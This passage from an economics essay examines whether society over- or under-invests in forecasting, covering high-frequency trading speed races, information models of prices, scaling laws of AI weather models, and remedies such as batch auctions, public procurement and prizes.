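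In their model, investors can pay a cost c to learn part of what determines an asset's return, or they can try to infer it from the price. Random changes in supply keep the price from revealing everything. Investors go on buying the information until those who have it are no better off, after paying for it, than those who don't. At that point:

uninformed investors' error variance / informed investors' error variance = e^(2ac)

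Here a measures how strongly investors dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, uninformed investors have an error variance about 10.5% higher than informed ones. If AI halved the cost of the information, more investors would buy it until the gap fell to about 5.1%. If half of the variation in returns is knowable in advance, the price would then reflect about 95% of that half, up from 89%.

More random trading does not make prices less accurate in this model, because it attracts just enough informed traders to offset the added noise. This supports the argument that poorly informed bettors help pay for accurate prices in prediction markets. But more accurate prices do not change what anyone produces in the model, so it cannot show whether the research is worth its cost to society.

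### The race for microseconds

Some trading firms spend heavily to react to public news slightly sooner than their rivals. Suppose a dealer in London is offering to sell a share for £10.00 when the price of US stock futures jumps in Chicago, making the share worth £10.01. The dealer rushes to cancel the offer while other firms rush to accept it. Even if they all see the news at the same moment, the exchange handles their messages one at a time, and if it handles another firm's message before the dealer's, the dealer sells the share for a penny less than it is worth. Dealers cover these losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices for all investors.

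The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim examined such opportunities between two investments that track the same US stock index. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, reports that the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, yet opportunities remained just as profitable, so traders had to be faster to make the same profit. In 2010 a new $300 million cable cut transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and within a few years firms were moving to faster microwave links.

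Ordinary market data do not record the firms that lose a race, because their orders fail. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's own message records, including failed orders, for about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. For the 100 largest, they found that:

- the average share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute
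- the most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second)
- races accounted for about 22% of trading volume
- the average race was worth only about £2

Across all the companies, six firms won 82% of the races.

At £2 a race, the prizes come to roughly £1,100 a day for each stock. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other investors about half a basis point on each trade, or 50p on £10,000. Since the total cost of trading immediately was about three basis points, ending the races would cut it by 17%. The Cato Institute puts the saving at £60 million a year on the London exchange, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide.

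Most of the $5 billion prize moves from one investor to another, so the waste is what firms spend on equipment and engineers to win it. If each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, n identical firms will together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. Six firms would spend 83% of it, or about $4 billion a year. This is only an illustration, because real firms are not identical and can use the same equipment for other kinds of trading.

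The worldwide figure is also uncertain because it extrapolates from one exchange in 2015. But the conclusion that the races are wasteful does not depend on the exact amount, since nobody can make a better production decision with ten microseconds' notice. That conclusion does not extend to computerised trading as a whole, which has made trading considerably cheaper, mostly in the 1990s and early 2000s.

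### Whether better prices help the economy

A common defence of spending on financial forecasts is that accurate share prices direct money to companies that can use it well. The value of this benefit depends on how much sooner a forecast corrects a price.

Suppose a trader uses a forecast to correct a price, and the correction leads investors to move $1 billion from projects that earn 7% a year to projects that earn 8%, a gain of $10 million a year. If the price would otherwise have stayed wrong for another year, the forecast is worth $10 million to the economy. If other traders would have corrected it a day later, the forecast is worth about $27,000, or about $1,100 if they would have corrected it an hour later. Even these smaller amounts are high estimates, because companies rarely change their investment plans within a day. The trader could make the same profit in all three cases.

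In *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?*, Hombert (2021) reviews the evidence on whether share prices have become more informative. One study measured how much better researchers could predict a company's profits from its accounts and share price than from its accounts alone. By this measure, US share prices became more informative over 50 years, but the trend began long before traders adopted AI. Later research found that prices became more informative only for large companies, and less informative for smaller ones. Hombert suggests that large companies produce more data for algorithms to learn from.

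The benefits may also be going to forecasts at the wrong horizon, since accuracy in forecasting companies' earnings has shifted from the long term to the short term, as described earlier. Hombert argues that managers will soon learn next quarter's sales anyway, but need long-term information to decide what to build.

This evidence mostly predates language models, which might do more for small companies than earlier algorithms did, as GPT-4's results with their shares suggest.

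Some trading firms study other traders' orders instead of companies. Using a theoretical model, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2020, *Long Run Growth of Financial Technology*) find that this displaces research into companies without making prices less informative. But they conclude that these strategies do not necessarily make the market as a whole easier to trade in, though firms often claim they do.

### What more accuracy costs

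How much money society should put into forecasting also depends on how much accuracy the money buys. Farboodi and Veldkamp argue that the returns to data used for prediction must eventually diminish, both because errors cannot fall below zero and because some of what happens is impossible to forecast. If 40% of the variation in demand is unpredictable and a firm's forecasts leave 45% unexplained, more data can remove at most five percentage points.

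Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, but with diminishing returns. In theory, the part of the error that comes from a short history is inversely proportional to the square root of the history's length. Going from 25 weeks of sales to 100 would halve it, and halving it again would take 400 weeks. Adding data on similar products generally did not improve the forecasts.

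Data also lose value as conditions change, and accurate forecasters lose the most. Suppose two shops estimate this week's demand with error variances of 1 and 0.1, and demand then shifts by a random amount with a variance of 1. If neither shop collects new data, their error variances rise to 2 and 1.1. The first shop loses half of its precision (one divided by the error variance), while the second loses 91%. A firm with excellent forecasts may therefore have to spend a great deal to keep them accurate.

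A new firm can have increasing returns at first. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, more data lead to better products and more sales, which generate more data. A firm with little data may sell at a loss to collect more, so early losses at a forecasting company do not prove that investors have put too much into it.

AI weather models allow more exact estimates of the returns to scale. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five designs on the same archive of past weather. Each time a model processed ten times as many examples, counting repeats, its average squared error fell by a roughly constant factor. That factor was up to 3.2 for the best design, Aurora, and about 2 to 3 for the others.

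Suppose each tenfold increase in spending divides the squared error by about 3.2, and the errors initially cost users $10 million a year. The first tenfold increase saves users $6.8 million a year, the second $2.2 million and the third $0.7 million, although each costs ten times as much as the one before.

On this curve, a seller that keeps only part of users' savings will spend far too little. Users' losses are proportional to 1/√C, where C is total spending, so a seller that keeps a share s of the savings maximizes its profit by spending an amount proportional to s^(2/3). A seller that keeps 2.2%, Nordhaus's estimate for innovators in general, would spend only about 8% of what would be best for everyone. Its squared error would be about 3.6 times what it would be with the best level of spending.

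Accuracy gains from more computing shrink sooner than a simple projection implies. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) found that error fell predictably as they increased computing a thousandfold. They then trained two larger models, with 5 and 37.5 times as much computing as the top of that range, and both were less accurate than predicted. Most likely, there was too little new data to train on. The two models were trained on the same archive about 6 and 14 times over, and began to fit its peculiarities.

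Computing is a small part of the cost of these models. Subramanian and colleagues trained a model that matched the accuracy of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's earlier model, in about six hours on 32 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs less than $400. GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips of the same generation, which would cost about $43,000. Experiments cost more than the final training run. Yu and colleagues used over 430,000 chip-hours to compare designs, which would cost about $860,000 at the same price.

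These amounts are tiny compared with the cost of the satellites, balloons and weather stations that supply the data. If data are now the main limit, any shortage of investment in AI weather forecasting is more likely to be in observations than in model training.

A better average score can also hide poor returns for particular users. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) tested models from the same family up to ten days ahead and found that the combined error could follow a neat scaling curve while many individual variables did badly at long range. A wind-farm operator deciding whether to pay for a larger model needs to know how much it improves wind forecasts at the relevant lead time.

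### Where investment is probably too high or too low

| Kind of forecasting | More likely error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public weather forecasting | Too little | High for poor countries, moderate for rich ones |
| Energy trading | Unclear | Low |
| Trading in microseconds | Too much | High |
| Prediction markets | Too much on popular bets, too little on useful questions | Moderate |
| General AI forecasters | Too little testing on decisions without a market | Low |

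Private companies have far too little reason to invest in improving public weather forecasts. By the earlier estimate, cutting US temperature errors by 1% would bring a net benefit of about $60 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, a permanent cut of that size would be worth about $600 million, but a company that kept 2.2% of the benefit would pay at most about $13 million to achieve it.

Governments fill much of the gap left by private investment, though they may still spend too little. In the United States, the past benefits of forecasting look large compared with the Weather Service's budget, but nobody has measured what the next 1% improvement would cost, so we can be only moderately confident that more spending is worthwhile. The case for spending more is stronger in poor countries, which can gain a great deal from existing methods.

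Energy traders can profit by making useful forecasts or by acting on information before their rivals. A firm that foresees a cold spell a week ahead may buy gas and store it, leaving more for people to use when it gets cold. Reading a public forecast a few seconds before rivals also earns a firm money, but it doesn't add to the supply. Citadel earns a lot from commodities, but its earnings don't show how much comes from each activity.

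Energy traders also duplicate one another's work. If five firms each spend $24 million on weather specialists and reach the same forecast, the economy pays $120 million for what one team could have provided. If their methods differ, the market price can combine their information and be more accurate than any one firm's forecast, so some of the duplication is worthwhile. Total spending could be too high or too low.

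The speed races are the strongest case of overinvestment. The winners profit at other investors' expense, the information is already public, and the time gained is too short for anyone to use.

On prediction markets, the rewards depend on what people enjoy betting on, and they seldom enjoy betting on the weather. A developer can therefore earn more by predicting the price of bitcoin five minutes ahead than by predicting floods. It is less clear that total spending is too high, because bettors may find the entertainment worth the money and some political forecasts help people plan.

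Companies invest in the language models behind general AI forecasters mainly for other uses, such as writing software and answering questions, and better forecasts are partly a by-product. Low profits from selling forecasts may therefore hold back progress less than they do in weather forecasting.

Underinvestment is more likely in testing. A reliable test of AI forecasts on questions that have no market price would help every buyer, but the organisation that ran it could charge for only a little of that benefit. Such tests are especially scarce for conditional questions. The evidence is thin because few studies have measured how much these forecasts improve organisations' decisions.

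### Remedies

Exchanges could end most speed races by matching orders in batches. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose collecting orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and matching them all at once. A firm that is five microseconds faster than its rivals gains an advantage only if news arrives in the last five microseconds of an interval, which is one chance in 20,000. The rest of the time, firms that want the same shares must compete on price, and the dealer no longer loses to whoever is fastest.

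Romero lists other proposals, including taxes, random delays and minimum times for which an offer must stand. Budish and colleagues prefer batching because it removes the underlying flaw, which is that exchanges treat time as continuous.

Exchanges have little reason to make the change themselves. According to the Cato Institute, exchanges earn most of their revenue by renting traders space next to the exchanges' computers. A US exchange would also have to pay for regulatory approval, and its rivals could then copy the design without paying for approval themselves. Regulators could remove this obstacle by covering the cost of approval or by requiring several exchanges to change together.

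A tax on all financial research would do more harm, because it would also discourage research that improves investment. In the earlier example from Grossman and Stiglitz's model, doubling the cost of information would lower the share of knowable variation that prices reflect from 89% to 78%.

When many people can use a forecast at once, the simplest remedy is to fund it publicly and release it for free. This works best for observations, since every forecaster can use the same readings, but officials have to judge which projects are worth the money. The test described earlier, withholding one kind of observation at a time, would help them choose.

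A government can also buy forecasts from private companies and publish them. Suppose it offered $20 million a year for each 1% cut in temperature errors, when each cut is worth $60 million to the public. Companies would pursue any improvement they could make for less than $20 million a year, and they would bear the loss if they failed. The government should base the payment on improvement over the best free forecast and score forecasts on the errors that matter to users, so that companies don't raise their scores in ways that help nobody.

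Prizes suit problems where nobody knows who is most likely to succeed. By the contest formula, five identical entrants competing for $10 million would spend $8 million in total. Some of that spending would duplicate effort, although entrants who try different methods may learn different things. The sponsor should require the winner to publish the method, because a winner who kept it secret could collect the prize and also trade on the forecast.

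Some developers don't need a prize, because they can trade on what they know. Hirshleifer points out that Eli Whitney, who spent years trying to enforce his patent on the cotton gin, might have profited by betting on the price of cotton or of the land that grew it. But such profits depend on how far prices move, which may have little to do with how much good an invention does. A better forecast of deadly heat could save hundreds of lives without moving any price much, so its developer would depend on a prize or a public contract far more than the developer of a better forecast of gas demand.
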